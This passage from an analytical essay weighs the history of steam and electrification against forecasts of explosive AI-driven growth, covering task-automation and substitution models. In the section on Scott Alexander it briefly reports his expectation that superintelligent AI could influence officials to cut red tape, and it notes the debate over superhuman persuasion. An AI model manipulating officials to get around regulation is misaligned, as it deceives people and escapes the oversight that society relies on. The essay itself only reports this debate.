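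The method makes it easy to see which number matters most. If AI were profitable in all the tasks it could affect, rather than 23% of them, the gain would be 2.9%. If it could affect tasks worth half of the economy, and firms used it in all of them and saved 40% of the cost, the gain would be 20%, or about 1.8% a year for a decade. Hulten's theorem is only an approximation for changes that large. The formula also allows only for a higher level of output, not a lasting rise in the growth rate, because it doesn't include AI that invents things.

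Acemoglu's estimate is often cited alongside Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that effects will come slowly even if AI improves fast. But he largely held AI's abilities fixed, using judgements of what language models could do in 2023 and results from early products. Better systems would raise both the share of tasks affected and the saving in each. His small number is therefore a forecast for a particular generation of AI, and is not evidence that adoption will stay slow once the technology is much better.

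### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

The J-curve and Acemoglu's formula don't settle how long a boost to growth will last. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) address this question in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* by sorting inventions into three types, all of which raise productivity growth for a time.

| Type | How it raises productivity | How long growth stays higher |
|---|---|---|
| Light bulb | People do the same work better or more cheaply | Until nearly everyone uses it |
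| Dynamo (a general-purpose technology) | It keeps improving and leads to many further inventions | For as long as the improvements and further inventions continue |
| Microscope (an invention that helps people invent) | It makes research cheaper | Longest, because it affects every later invention |

Electric light helped workers see what they were doing and reduced accidents. If it raised output per worker by 5% and took 25 years to reach every workplace, it would add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth during those years and nothing afterward.

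The dynamo, which generates electricity, affected growth like a series of separate inventions. In factories it first saved some energy and later allowed new layouts, which brought a larger gain. Electricity also made possible new processes, such as melting scrap steel in electric furnaces. If an invention as valuable as the light bulb appeared every five years and each took 25 years to spread, five would be spreading at any time, and together they would add 1 percentage point to growth. After the last one appeared, the extra growth would fade over the next 25 years.

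It is hard to know in advance how long such a series will last. Krugman thinks people who compare AI with electrification should give equal attention to information technology, whose productivity boom in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early, and to the boom after the Second World War, which was not driven by any radically new technology.

The microscope is the most important type for the dispute about growth, since it comes closest to a lasting rise in the rate. Baily and colleagues say that such inventions yield a sustained increase in productivity growth. Whether "sustained" means permanent depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. A common way to write this is:

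growth rate of technology = research efficiency × number of researchers ÷ A^β

A is the level of technology, and a larger β means that each advance makes the next one much harder. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and technology by 1%, rates that can continue indefinitely if β is 4. An AI tool that doubles research efficiency would immediately raise technology growth to 2%. But faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so growth would fall to about 1.5% after ten years and 1.1% after about 43. Technology would end up roughly 19% more advanced than without the tool. On these assumptions, even a microscope raises growth only temporarily, though the effect lasts for decades. Growth would stay higher only if the tool kept improving or if AI systems added to the number of researchers, as proponents of explosive growth expect.

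Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is both a dynamo and a microscope, which they consider encouraging for the level of productivity. They are more cautious about productivity growth, because it depends on how fast the economy reaches the new level, and past technologies of this importance took a long time to integrate. They also allow that generative AI may matter no more than earlier information technology, whose effects are already part of the historical trend.

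A technology can be general-purpose, as the dynamo was, without sharply raising economic growth. The sixteen general-purpose technologies that Baily and colleagues list include domesticated plants, writing, iron and printing. England had all four for well over a century while output per head barely grew.

### Which causes of electricity's delay apply to AI

Electricity spread slowly through factories for several reasons, and only some of them apply to AI. In *We're in 1905*, a newsletter article that favours comparing AI with electrification, the data engineer Joe Reis accepts that part of the 40-year delay was physical, because owners had to demolish multi-storey brick factories. He writes that software and reporting lines are hard to change, but easier than those buildings were.

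| Cause of the delay in factories | Counterpart in AI | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engines and shafts still worked, so replacing them early wasted money | Most office workers already have the computers they need, though old software and scattered records get in the way | Weak |
| Multi-storey buildings suited line shafts | Work procedures suit human staff, but changing them needs no construction | Partial |
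| Toolmakers had designed machines for belts | Software companies designed programs for human users, but can update them quickly | Partial |
| Motors and wiring cost the owner a great deal, and cheap power came late | Users pay a fee, while AI companies bear the cost of chips and data centres | Moved from user to supplier |
| Engineers worked out new layouts one site at a time | Firms have to discover by trial where AI helps | Close, though firms can copy software and instructions cheaply |
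| Managers had to hire, train and organise workers differently | Firms have to do the same | Close |
| No strong equivalent | Licensing, liability and professional rules | Stronger for AI |

The physical causes of slow electrification are the weakest part of the parallel for firms that use AI, but they matter more for the companies that supply it. In his talk with Narayanan, O'Reilly compared shortages of chips, data centres and electric power with the roads and fuel networks that cars needed before they could change the economy. These shortages could slow AI's effects, but they would cause a different kind of delay, which money can shorten.

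Narayanan and Kapoor think that easy access speeds up the diffusion of AI only slightly, because it removes only one of the steps involved. They admit that AI adoption feels different from earlier waves of technology, and that they at first wrongly dismissed this feeling as a bias. Someone who went online in the 1990s had several years to get used to the internet while computers and connections became cheaper. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it.

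Suppliers of both technologies have helped customers with the later steps. OpenAI now sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, much as Detroit Edison once helped factories install motors. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI system can also help with its own adoption by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records or teaching staff to use it. The better AI becomes at such work, the less convincing step 4 of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is for the technical parts of adaptation, though this does not extend to persuading a regulator or settling which department loses its budget.

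Reis also points out that the owners who redesigned their factories in the 1920s were often newcomers, or younger managers who had never thought of the old layout as normal. If new firms did much of the redesign, the delay depended partly on how fast they could enter an industry and take customers from the old ones. New firms may do this faster in software than in manufacturing, where a newcomer had to build a factory first. The process is likely to be slow in hospitals, schools and government, where new organisations rarely replace old ones.

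We therefore can't tell from the history of electricity how long reorganisation alone takes. Power became cheap in most of American industry only between 1914 and 1917, and the productivity surge began around 1919. Counting from cheap power, the delay was closer to ten years than forty. That probably understates the time needed, because some owners and engineers had been experimenting since the 1890s and the others could learn from them. Forty years probably overstates it for AI, because for much of that time power was expensive and owners didn't want to scrap working steam plant.

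If AI has to work through existing organisations, a range of one to four decades is still far longer than the year or two that Narayanan attributes to some technology leaders. But one decade is much shorter than a reader would expect from a forecast of "decades".

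## What each side does with the evidence it does not cite

An author who relies on one half of the historical record can still treat the other half fairly by mentioning it and giving a good reason for discounting it. The accusation of selective use is hardest to support against Davidson's report on explosive growth, because he spent much of it answering objections, including one about slow adjustment.

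### Davidson on delay

Davidson listed several bottlenecks that growth models leave out, including regulation, the supply of materials, slow physical experiments and the time people need to adjust to new technology. He thought there was a less than 50% chance that some bottleneck would keep growth below 30% a year. He argued that firms and governments would have huge incentives to remove obstacles, and that only one country would need to do so. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, about a third of that rate. People already manage businesses that grow by 30% a year. AI workers might be much faster than human ones, and some bacteria can double in number every ten minutes.

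Most of these examples show that something can grow quickly, not that a whole economy can reorganise quickly. China was catching up with richer countries, as Davidson acknowledged. A business growing by 30% a year hires staff and buys equipment from a much larger economy around it, but the world economy has no larger economy to hire or buy from. Bacteria don't have to change how they live to multiply. None of his replies draws on how long steam or electricity took to spread, and he admitted that he had spent very little time on the issue.

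The point about one country is stronger. If a country with 1% of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would produce half of world output after about twenty years. A country that began with a quarter of world output would get there in about five. Resistance elsewhere would therefore delay explosive growth without preventing it. But this assumes the first country can reorganise quickly, and a lack of regulation would not guarantee that.

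Davidson also used slow diffusion to defend his forecast. The economist William Nordhaus had run seven tests on American data to see whether a growth explosion was approaching. Five showed no sign of one, and the other two showed movement so slow that the explosion would come around 2100. Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth by 2040 but not his probability for the second half of the century. He also cited Brynjolfsson's view that economic effects lag decades behind a new technology, so disappointing statistics need not rule out optimism about the technology's future.

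If that is right, explosive growth should also come decades after the AI that makes it possible. Davidson cited the lag but did not draw this conclusion, which matters for his forecast. With a forty-year lag, AI able to replace human workers in 2050 would have its full effect in 2090, but if it arrived in 2070, its full effect would come after his cut-off of 2100. He put the probability of explosive growth this century above 10% in his main text and at about 30% in his description of an appendix. A forty-year lag would lower those figures without making them negligible. It would weaken a forecast that AI will transform the economy within ten years much more.

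### Benjamin Jones's review

The economist Benjamin Jones, who has written about AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Chad Jones, reviewed Davidson's report in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*. He thought 30% growth very unlikely but did not dispute that growth had risen historically. He cited Lant Pritchett's argument that people cannot survive below a certain income, so incomes can't have been growing at modern rates for long. Benjamin Jones put American income per head at about 100 times that minimum. Income growing by 2% a year rises 100-fold in about 230 years, so if growth had always been that fast, Americans would have been at the minimum around 1790 and everyone before them below it.

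Jones objected to using the rise in growth from 0.3% to 3% as a precedent for another tenfold rise. If the earlier rate was really 0.03%, growth has risen 100-fold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth plausible. In both cases, growth rose by about 3 percentage points. He concluded that history shows growth can rise by 3 points, and that nothing like a 30-point rise has ever happened.

Davidson agreed that the ratio depends heavily on the early figure, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to dismiss 3% growth and would have been wrong. He also suggested counting only growth rates that had lasted for several doublings of world output, to exclude arbitrarily low ones. This rule doesn't support the tenfold figure. Estimates of world population imply growth of about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and the population doubled about five times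 in that period. The rise from there to 3% is about 75-fold. The 1600 example does show that a lack of precedent isn't enough reason to dismiss 30% growth, which is all Davidson claimed for it.

Jones next questioned whether an economy could adjust to growth of 30% a year, which would make people about 700 times richer after 25 years (he rounded this to 1,000). He doubted that this could happen without replacing most of the economy's equipment. The change from horses to aeroplanes required airports, suppliers and new skills, and left few stables or coach drivers. Growth of 30% would require a bigger change in far less time. Owners of the old equipment would resist, as would workers whose skills became worthless. Governments already struggle with job losses at ordinary growth rates, and most people live in countries that have not managed to use existing technology.

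Davidson replied that some kinds of growth need little new infrastructure. World output per head was about $10,000 a year, while some people consumed more than $1 million a year. If AI let everyone consume that much, average income would rise 100-fold, which over 18 years would mean growth of about 30% a year. He also imagined that AI systems as capable as the best human experts could supply as much medical advice, teaching and legal work as people wanted, with a qualified human approving the result where the law required it. They could also guide plumbers and factory workers through difficult jobs.

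The first suggestion is weak, because someone who spends $1 million a year buys large houses, travel and other people's time, and supplying those to everyone would take a lot of building. Jones objected instead that poor countries often fail to adopt existing technology because of corruption, conflict or insecure property rights, and that he had seen no account of how AI would solve those problems.

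Expert services are a better example, but Jones thought their effect on total output would soon fade, as spending shifted to things AI could not supply. He estimated that even if AI became infinitely productive at half of the economy's tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculated a fourfold rise, using what he understood to be the standard assumption about how easily one kind of output can replace another. An economy growing by 30% a year would reach a 50% gain in about a year and a half and a fourfold rise in a little over five years. Either gain could allow a burst of explosive growth, but for growth to stay that high, AI would have to keep taking over further tasks. Davidson thought it might, through research or by controlling robots.

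Davidson conceded that political resistance could cause a significant but not permanent delay, and Jones that 30% growth would be more plausible if it lasted only for a limited period, such as a decade. Davidson's best reason for discounting delay is therefore that it is temporary. This is a good reason in a forecast that runs to 2100, but it does not help predict when the change will happen.

### Whether AI could remove the delay itself

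Some growth proponents argue that the old delays won't apply to AI at all, because AI could do the work of fitting itself into the economy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report this argument in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, and cite Leopold Aschenbrenner for it. They explain that highly capable systems, unlike existing AI, might adapt to each organisation, solve the problems of their own deployment and learn on the job. Earlier technologies could do none of this, so on this view their slow spread may be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

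This directly answers the evidence from steam and electricity by identifying a difference that affects one cause of the delay, the work of redesigning each factory, but the delay had other causes. Sarma and colleagues also report that people who expect slow diffusion reply that regulation, liability, infrastructure and public opposition would slow adoption whatever AI could do.

Electrification is a possible test of how much the work of integration matters. Detroit Edison provided free engineering and installation, which relieved factory owners of some of that work. If factories in Detroit reorganised much earlier than similar factories elsewhere, that would be evidence that the work of integration caused much of the delay.

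Present-day evidence is less helpful, and Sarma and colleagues think the dispute may be hard to settle gradually. Fast early use of AI supports rapid diffusion, but its small effect on national statistics so far fits either slow diffusion or the early dip of a productivity J-curve. Proponents can add that current data are no guide to systems able to remove their own obstacles. Current data then can't refute the argument, but it also has little evidence behind it yet. The RAND review isn't independent evidence either, since it summarises other people's positions. Language models wrote most of the draft, which the human researchers directed, checked and revised. The researchers also thank both Kokotajlo and Narayanan for comments.

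### Alexander's answer to slow diffusion

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor had studied about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which offenders will commit further crimes. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, which Narayanan and Kapoor attributed largely to safety concerns. For example, a tool sold by Epic to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

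Alexander replied that they were looking at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones would determine the speed of adoption. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool needs meetings, a contract, technical staff and training sessions, but a doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion without any of these. He cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. He thought AI was easy to fit into most work because people can consult it much as they would an assistant.

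When Alexander argues against slow diffusion, he discusses doctors, lawyers and programmers but not steam engines or electric motors. Factory history counts against his claim about aggressive adopters. General Electric and others reorganised their plants around electric motors in the 1890s, but productivity in American manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s. If a tenth of firms doubled their output per worker and the rest changed nothing, average output per worker would rise by only about 10%. The fastest firms can set the pace for the whole economy only if others copy them or lose customers to them, and both take time.

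Alexander's argument is stronger for the groups he considers most important: AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models. Alexander expects them to use AI to build better AI until they have superintelligence, which could overcome other bottlenecks, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. The slow electrification of factories has little bearing on what happens inside an AI company, though it is relevant to how AI spreads from those companies to the rest of the economy. Alexander accepts that industry presents more barriers, especially where firms would have to build robots and refit factories, but he thinks AI could help firms overcome them and refers readers elsewhere for the reasons.

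### The reply that Alexander "talks past" them

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide to AI as Normal Technology that Alexander's essay "mostly talks past us". They declined to answer it point by point because they expected to talk past him in turn. They preferred moderated conversations, and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year. They believe the two sides hold different worldviews, each with its own assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence. Alexander thinks the main disagreement is about whether AI will begin to improve itself rapidly. Narayanan and Kapoor give that question much less weight, because they think better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the AI.

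They also disputed the evidence about doctors. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The survey Alexander cited must have counted different things, and people who quote only the headline figures will disagree about how fast medicine is changing.

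The complaint is less convincing about self-improvement. Alexander did address bottlenecks outside the AI when he suggested that superintelligent systems could influence the officials responsible for those bottlenecks. Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with him is a factual one about what AI will be able to do. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Neither side can support its view of superhuman persuasion with the history of steam or electricity.

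### What Narayanan and Kapoor take from the Industrial Revolution

Narayanan and Kapoor use more historical evidence than the slow spread of electricity. In his World Bank slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that most future work will consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control, and he presents the Industrial Revolution as an earlier case of a "near-total redefinition of work". The simplest version of the accusation, that they ignore how much changed in that period, is therefore wrong.

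When he turns to productivity, however, Narayanan uses the internet as his precedent. He notes that most knowledge work now depends on the internet, which destroyed some professions but helped workers in the great majority of jobs. These changes took a few decades and had only small effects on productivity. On this view, AI would change work as thoroughly as the Industrial Revolution did but might raise productivity as little as the internet did. The slides don't explain why he switches precedents, even though in Britain the redefinition of work came with a lasting rise in growth. The slides only outline a talk, so the gap in the argument may be smaller than it looks, but it is the best evidence for the accusation against this side.

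They could seem to be avoiding the same subject by refusing to forecast beyond a certain point. They describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than today and write that they do not know what comes after it. They compare this to the start of the First Industrial Revolution, when they think people could usefully have imagined an industrial world but nobody could have foreseen electricity. They add that progress will not necessarily stop once AI is that advanced, and that they may have to revise parts of their framework.

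This limits what they claim but does not dismiss the growth break, since they argue neither that growth won't rise again nor that the earlier rise was unimportant. Their second reason for not describing the world of 2035 or 2045 is that people's choices could lead to radically different futures, including one like *AI 2027*.

But this limit does not explain why Narayanan and Kapoor leave out growth. In their analogy, an observer could usefully have imagined the industrial world, and the rise in British growth was part of that world. Crafts and Mills put the peak in growth in 1857, more than twenty years before the first central power stations. If AI followed the same pattern, growth could rise within the period that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They say they look no further ahead because they reject a "fast takeoff", a very rapid rise in AI's abilities, so someone who thinks a fast takeoff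 likely has no reason to stop where they do.

The omission does not undermine the forecast that AI's effects will take decades. British growth took two or three generations to quadruple, so a slow transition is compatible with a lasting rise in growth. The omission matters more for readers who take "normal" to mean that growth will stay near 2% a year. The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes a passage in which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise continuity between the past and future effects of technology on society. That past includes a lasting rise in growth, so continuity with it can't rule out another rise.

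### Writers who accept both halves

Jason Crawford (Roots of Progress, 2024) expects AI to raise growth a great deal and to take decades to do it. He points out that two hundred years after Newcomen's engine, farmers were still ploughing with horses. Railways at first increased the number of horses, because people needed them to carry goods between the station and the farm or house. This observation appears in an American agricultural census from 1860.

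Crawford also accepts the historical evidence on growth. He writes that growth was a few hundredths of a percent a year in the Stone Age, fractions of a percent in the agricultural age and single-digit percentages in the industrial age, so sustained double-digit growth in an age of AI "seems not-crazy" to him. Agriculture took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, and he guesses that AI will take decades.

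Crawford's figures for early growth are as uncertain as Hanson's, and he extrapolates his guess about timing from only two earlier transitions. He expects physical reality, missing data and social constraints to slow AI down, but if those constraints persist, they could also keep growth below 10% after the transition. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing their view with that of *AI 2027* risks an inconsistent "hodgepodge". Crawford's position is consistent, because an economy can take a long time to reach a high growth rate, but he needs a reason to think that the constraints will eventually ease.

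White House economists also mention both halves in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President. The chapter begins with the "Great Divergence", the widening gap between industrialising countries and the rest of the world, and raises the possibility that AI could cause a second one. The opening passage does not mention how slowly the first one happened. Britain's output per head grew by about 1.2% a year between 1830 and 1870. At that rate, a country would take nearly sixty years to become twice as rich as one that started at the same level and did not grow.

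A few pages later, the economists write that firms have to adopt a new technology and then adapt their operations, and that many of the productivity gains of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. They conclude that productivity is a late indicator of AI's effects, so they follow investment, model performance and company revenues instead. Like Davidson, they use this delay to explain why AI's productivity gains aren't visible yet, but not to estimate when they will appear.

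They also claim that spending on AI added to American output at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, and that this seems to rule out the lowest estimates of AI's effect. Acemoglu's is the lowest they list. But building a data centre adds to output whether or not AI later makes anyone more productive, and Acemoglu was estimating that later gain in productivity.

The White House economists cite a 2001 estimate by Hanson that growth would reach 45% a year if AI could do everything people do. They treat this most extreme case as largely outside their scope, explaining that they want to focus on AI with narrower abilities and on what they can measure today.

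### How far the accusation holds

| Text | Half cited | Treatment of the other half | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Rise in growth | Lists slow adjustment as a possible bottleneck, and cites adoption lags to explain weak current data | One fast-growing country would be enough, so delay is temporary |
| Benjamin Jones | Both | Accepts the rise in growth but doubts that 30% is possible | New equipment, political resistance and bottlenecks |
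| Self-integration argument, as Sarma and colleagues report it | Slow diffusion | Treats it as a poor guide to highly capable AI | AI could solve its own deployment problems |
| Alexander, for the AI Futures Project | Neither, in his case against slow diffusion | Rejects slow diffusion using recent evidence | Aggressive users set the pace, and AI is easy to use |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, in their guide and slides | Slow diffusion, and the change in work during the Industrial Revolution | Do not discuss the rise in growth where they cite the Industrial Revolution | None for growth; they decline to forecast the distant future |
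| Crawford, in Roots of Progress | Both | Expects high growth after a transition of decades | Past transitions were slow but raised growth |
| White House | Both | Notes the delay but does not use it to date the gains | Productivity is a late indicator |

Davidson and Alexander both discuss slow diffusion and explain why they discount it, so they can't fairly be accused of leaving out evidence. Davidson's reason is good for a forecast that covers a whole century, and Alexander's is good for AI companies but poor for factories. Davidson is open to a narrower criticism, because he used adoption lags to excuse weak data without adding them to his own dates.

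The accusation partly holds against Narayanan and Kapoor. They state how far ahead they are willing to forecast, and a later rise in growth would not contradict their timescale. But they use the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for a huge change in work without discussing the rise in growth that came with it, and Narayanan switches to the internet as the precedent for AI's effect on productivity without explaining why.

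## A growth model that yields both slow diffusion and faster growth

A new way of producing things can take a century to spread through an economy and still leave it growing several times as fast as before. Simple arithmetic is enough to show this for an economy with a modern and a traditional sector that grow at different constant rates.

### Two sectors growing at different rates

Let s be the modern sector's share of output, g_m its growth rate, and g_t the growth rate of the traditional sector. Suppose for now that both produce the same kind of thing, as spinning mills and hand spinners both produced yarn, so that total output is their sum. Each sector then adds to growth in proportion to its size:

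growth of total output = s · g_m + (1 − s) · g_t

The odds, s/(1 − s), are modern output divided by traditional output. They grow at a constant rate, g_m − g_t, and reach 1 when the modern sector produces half of everything. Starting from a share s₀, that takes:

years to reach half of output = ln((1 − s₀)/s₀) / (g_m − g_t)

A modern sector that starts with 5% of output has to grow 19-fold relative to the traditional one to match its size. The natural logarithm of 19 (ln 19) is about 2.94. If the modern sector grows by 3.5% a year and the traditional one by 0.5%, catching up takes 2.94/0.03, or about 98 years. With rates of 30% and 2%, it takes 2.94/0.28, or about 10.5 years.

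| Modern share of output | Year reached (3.5% and 0.5%) | Growth of total output | Year reached (30% and 2%) | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.65% | 0 | 3.4% |
| 10% | 25 | 0.8% | 2.7 | 4.8% |
| 25% | 62 | 1.25% | 6.6 | 9% |
| 50% | 98 | 2% | 10.5 | 16% |
| 75% | 135 | 2.75% | 14.4 | 23% |
| 95% | 196 | 3.35% | 21 | 28.6% |

These numbers are illustrative, and neither pair of growth rates describes two real sectors. The first pair starts near the growth rate of British output before 1760, and the second ends near the usual threshold for explosive growth. The formula assumes continuous growth. If growth compounds once a year instead, the waits are about 100 and 12 years.

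Neither sector speeds up in either example, so total growth rises only because the faster sector becomes a larger part of the economy. In the slow example, the growth rate is just 0.15 percentage points higher after 25 years, a change eighteenth-century records could hardly show, but it has tripled after a century. A historian looking back on that century would see a growth break, even though people living through it would have seen slow diffusion.

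The model also links the two lessons, because the gap between the sectors' growth rates determines both how far overall growth can rise and how soon. If a sector with 5% of output grows by 30% a year while the rest grows by 2%, it can't take a century to become dominant. A long delay before explosive growth is possible only if the fast sector starts tiny. At the same rates, a sector that began with a millionth of output would take about 39 years to reach 5%, and only 10.5 more to reach half.

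Hanson suggested looking for new growth modes in small activities of this kind before they affect total output. For the industrial mode, his candidate was science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world output still took around a century to double.

The dispute about AI is largely over the value of g_m, which the model takes as given. A value of 30% is far too high if firms can use AI well only after reorganising, because the sector that uses it well will then grow only as fast as firms reorganise. That value may not be too high if AI systems can build and run new capacity themselves.

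### When the sectors are not interchangeable

Cheap yarn can replace expensive yarn, but it can't replace food or nursing. Economists allow for this with a function that combines the outputs of the two sectors, M and T:

Y = [a · M^ρ + (1 − a) · T^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight a reflects how much people value the modern product, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one product replaces the other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes, as in the first model. Now s is the modern sector's share of spending, and the formula for total growth still holds. The odds become (a/(1 − a)) · (M/T)^ρ, so they grow at ρ(g_m − g_t), and the modern sector takes 1/ρ times as long to reach half of output.

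| ρ | Years to half of output (3.5% and 0.5%) | Years to half of output (30% and 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 196 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 981 | 105 |
| 0 | never; the share stays at 5% | never; the share stays at 5% |
| below 0 | never; the share shrinks | never; the share shrinks |

When modern output grows faster than traditional output, its relative price falls. When ρ is above zero, people buy so much more of it that they spend a larger share of their income on it. When ρ is below zero, they buy only a little more, and their spending shifts to traditional output.

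Suppose people split their spending equally between cloth and nursing and ρ is −1. Ten times as much cloth with the same amount of nursing would raise total output by 82%, while cloth's share of spending would fall from 50% to 9%. No amount of cloth could more than double total output. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with rapid productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy while slower ones expand.

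The fast example reverses when ρ is −1. If the modern sector grows 30% a year and the other sector 2%, the modern sector's share of spending falls from 50% to 5% in 10.5 years. Total growth falls from 16% to 3.4% over the same period and eventually approaches 2%, the slow sector's growth rate.

Hanson used the same function to join his growth modes and estimated ρ at 0.094 for industry and farming. His industrial mode grows by about 11% a year and his farming mode by less than 0.1%. If the two were perfect substitutes, industry would go from 5% to half of the total in about 27 years. With ρ at 0.094, it takes nearly 290 years, so the industrial mode in his model becomes dominant only around 2020.

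Fixed growth rates don't show where the workers and machines come from. A modern sector with 5% of the workforce can double by hiring one in nineteen of the remaining workers, but one with 60% can't double by hiring. The modern sector's growth should therefore slow as it becomes dominant, unless AI systems supply the extra labor. When ρ is below zero, workers and capital tend to move into the slow sector instead and raise its output.

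Trade can also loosen a bottleneck. Britain sold cotton cloth abroad and bought food with the proceeds, so farming held back British mills less than it would have in a closed economy. The world as a whole can't import, so a bottleneck that one country escapes through trade may still limit world output.

### Weak links and the movement of tasks

If ρ is below zero and each sector keeps its own tasks, growth should have faded as machines improved. It did not, because machines kept taking over tasks that people had done. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat output as the product of many tasks, each done by workers until somebody automates it and by capital afterwards. If β is the fraction of tasks already automated, K capital and L labour, then:

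capital's share of income ÷ labour's share = (β/(1 − β))^(1−ρ) · (K/L)^ρ

When ρ is below zero, automating more tasks raises capital's share, while more capital per worker lowers it, because automated goods become cheap. If ρ is −1 and capital per worker grows by 2% a year, the ratio of automated to remaining tasks has to grow by 1% a year to keep the shares constant. Aghion and colleagues show that the two forces can balance indefinitely. In their example, a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated every year, growth is steady, and capital's share settles at about a third even as the automated fraction approaches 100%. This could explain why two centuries of automation have not caused explosive growth.

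Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure these forces in the American economy. They call tasks that nothing else can replace "weak links", and set ρ at about −2.3 (an elasticity of substitution of 0.3). Part of their evidence is the share of business income paid to computers, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. A negative ρ would produce this fall. But this evidence is about computers that people operate, and AI that can do the operator's job may be a closer substitute for labour.

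When ρ is below zero, M^ρ approaches zero as M grows without limit, and total output rises by a factor of (1 − s)^(1/ρ) if nothing else changes. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinite productivity in producing it would raise output by less than 1%. Infinite productivity in all cognitive labour, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by about 19% (they give 18%).

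Jones and Tonetti simulate two paths for growth in which automation also speeds up research. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. If about 3% of tasks do, growth eventually falls back to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve at their work.

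In the slower version, the paths for full and incomplete automation are indistinguishable for 75 years, so an economy's statistics could look the same whether it was heading for explosive growth or stagnation.

The measurements behind the simulations are fragile. Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". On those estimates, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people in American business. If the true rate of automation were half as high, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points. The simulated growth rates are better read as examples of how weak links work than as forecasts.

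### Why proponents think weak links need not bind

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that tasks are complements and that people may keep doing some of them. They estimate that if AI did 90% of tasks with unlimited productivity and ρ were −1, output would rise 100-fold. The formula in the previous section gives only a tenfold rise here because it leaves output in the remaining tasks unchanged, while Erdil and Besiroglu let all the freed workers and equipment move into those tasks. If workers and equipment moved in the same way in Jones and Tonetti's example of cognitive labour, output would rise by 78% instead of 19%. Jones and Tonetti's simulations do let labour move, so this affects only the one-off figures.

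The growth that a given rise produces depends on how long the rise takes. The table uses Erdil and Besiroglu's method with two values of ρ.

| Tasks that still need people | ρ | Total rise in output | Average growth if it takes 10 years | Average growth if it takes 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 100-fold | 58% a year | 12% a year |
| 10% | −2.3 | 27-fold | 39% a year | 9% a year |
| 25% | −1 | 16-fold | 32% a year | 7% a year |
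| 25% | −2.3 | 7-fold | 22% a year | 5% a year |

Even with weak links as strong as Jones and Tonetti's, automating three-quarters of tasks within ten years would raise growth above 20% a year. When automation takes forty years, growth does not come near 30% a year in any row of the table. In these cases, the speed of diffusion matters more than the value of ρ.

The method overstates the gains, because no AI will be infinitely productive. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI supplied only nine times as much work as people do on each task, output could rise at most about tenfold. They also estimated that the world's computing hardware at the time could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers.

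The two papers disagree about ρ partly because they rely on different surveys of evidence. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range that corresponds to ρ between −1.2 and −0.14, and consider values below about −2 implausible. Jones and Tonetti take their −2.3 from another review. Jones and Tonetti add that the published estimates understate the problem, because they measure how easily firms swap capital for labour, which includes the effect of automating further tasks. But both papers infer ρ from past substitution between labour and capital, which is indirect evidence about machines able to do almost any job. Davidson's case for explosive growth depends on the assumption that AI would make capital a far better substitute for labour.

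The timing of automation matters as much as its extent. Erdil and Besiroglu observe that the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable, because each removes one of the few remaining bottlenecks. If ρ is −1 and AI takes over 1% of today's tasks every year, growth from automation is twice the percentage of remaining tasks automated that year. It starts at 2%, reaches 4% after fifty years, when half the tasks remain, and 20% after ninety, when a tenth remain. It passes 30% after about 93 years. If AI instead took over 1% of the *remaining* tasks each year, as in Aghion and colleagues' example, growth would stay at 2% forever.

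After ten years, growth rates on the two paths differ by only about 0.2 percentage points, so the paths are hard to distinguish from early evidence even though only one ends in an explosion. Slow diffusion at the beginning is therefore only weak evidence against explosive growth at the end, but it is not evidence for it.

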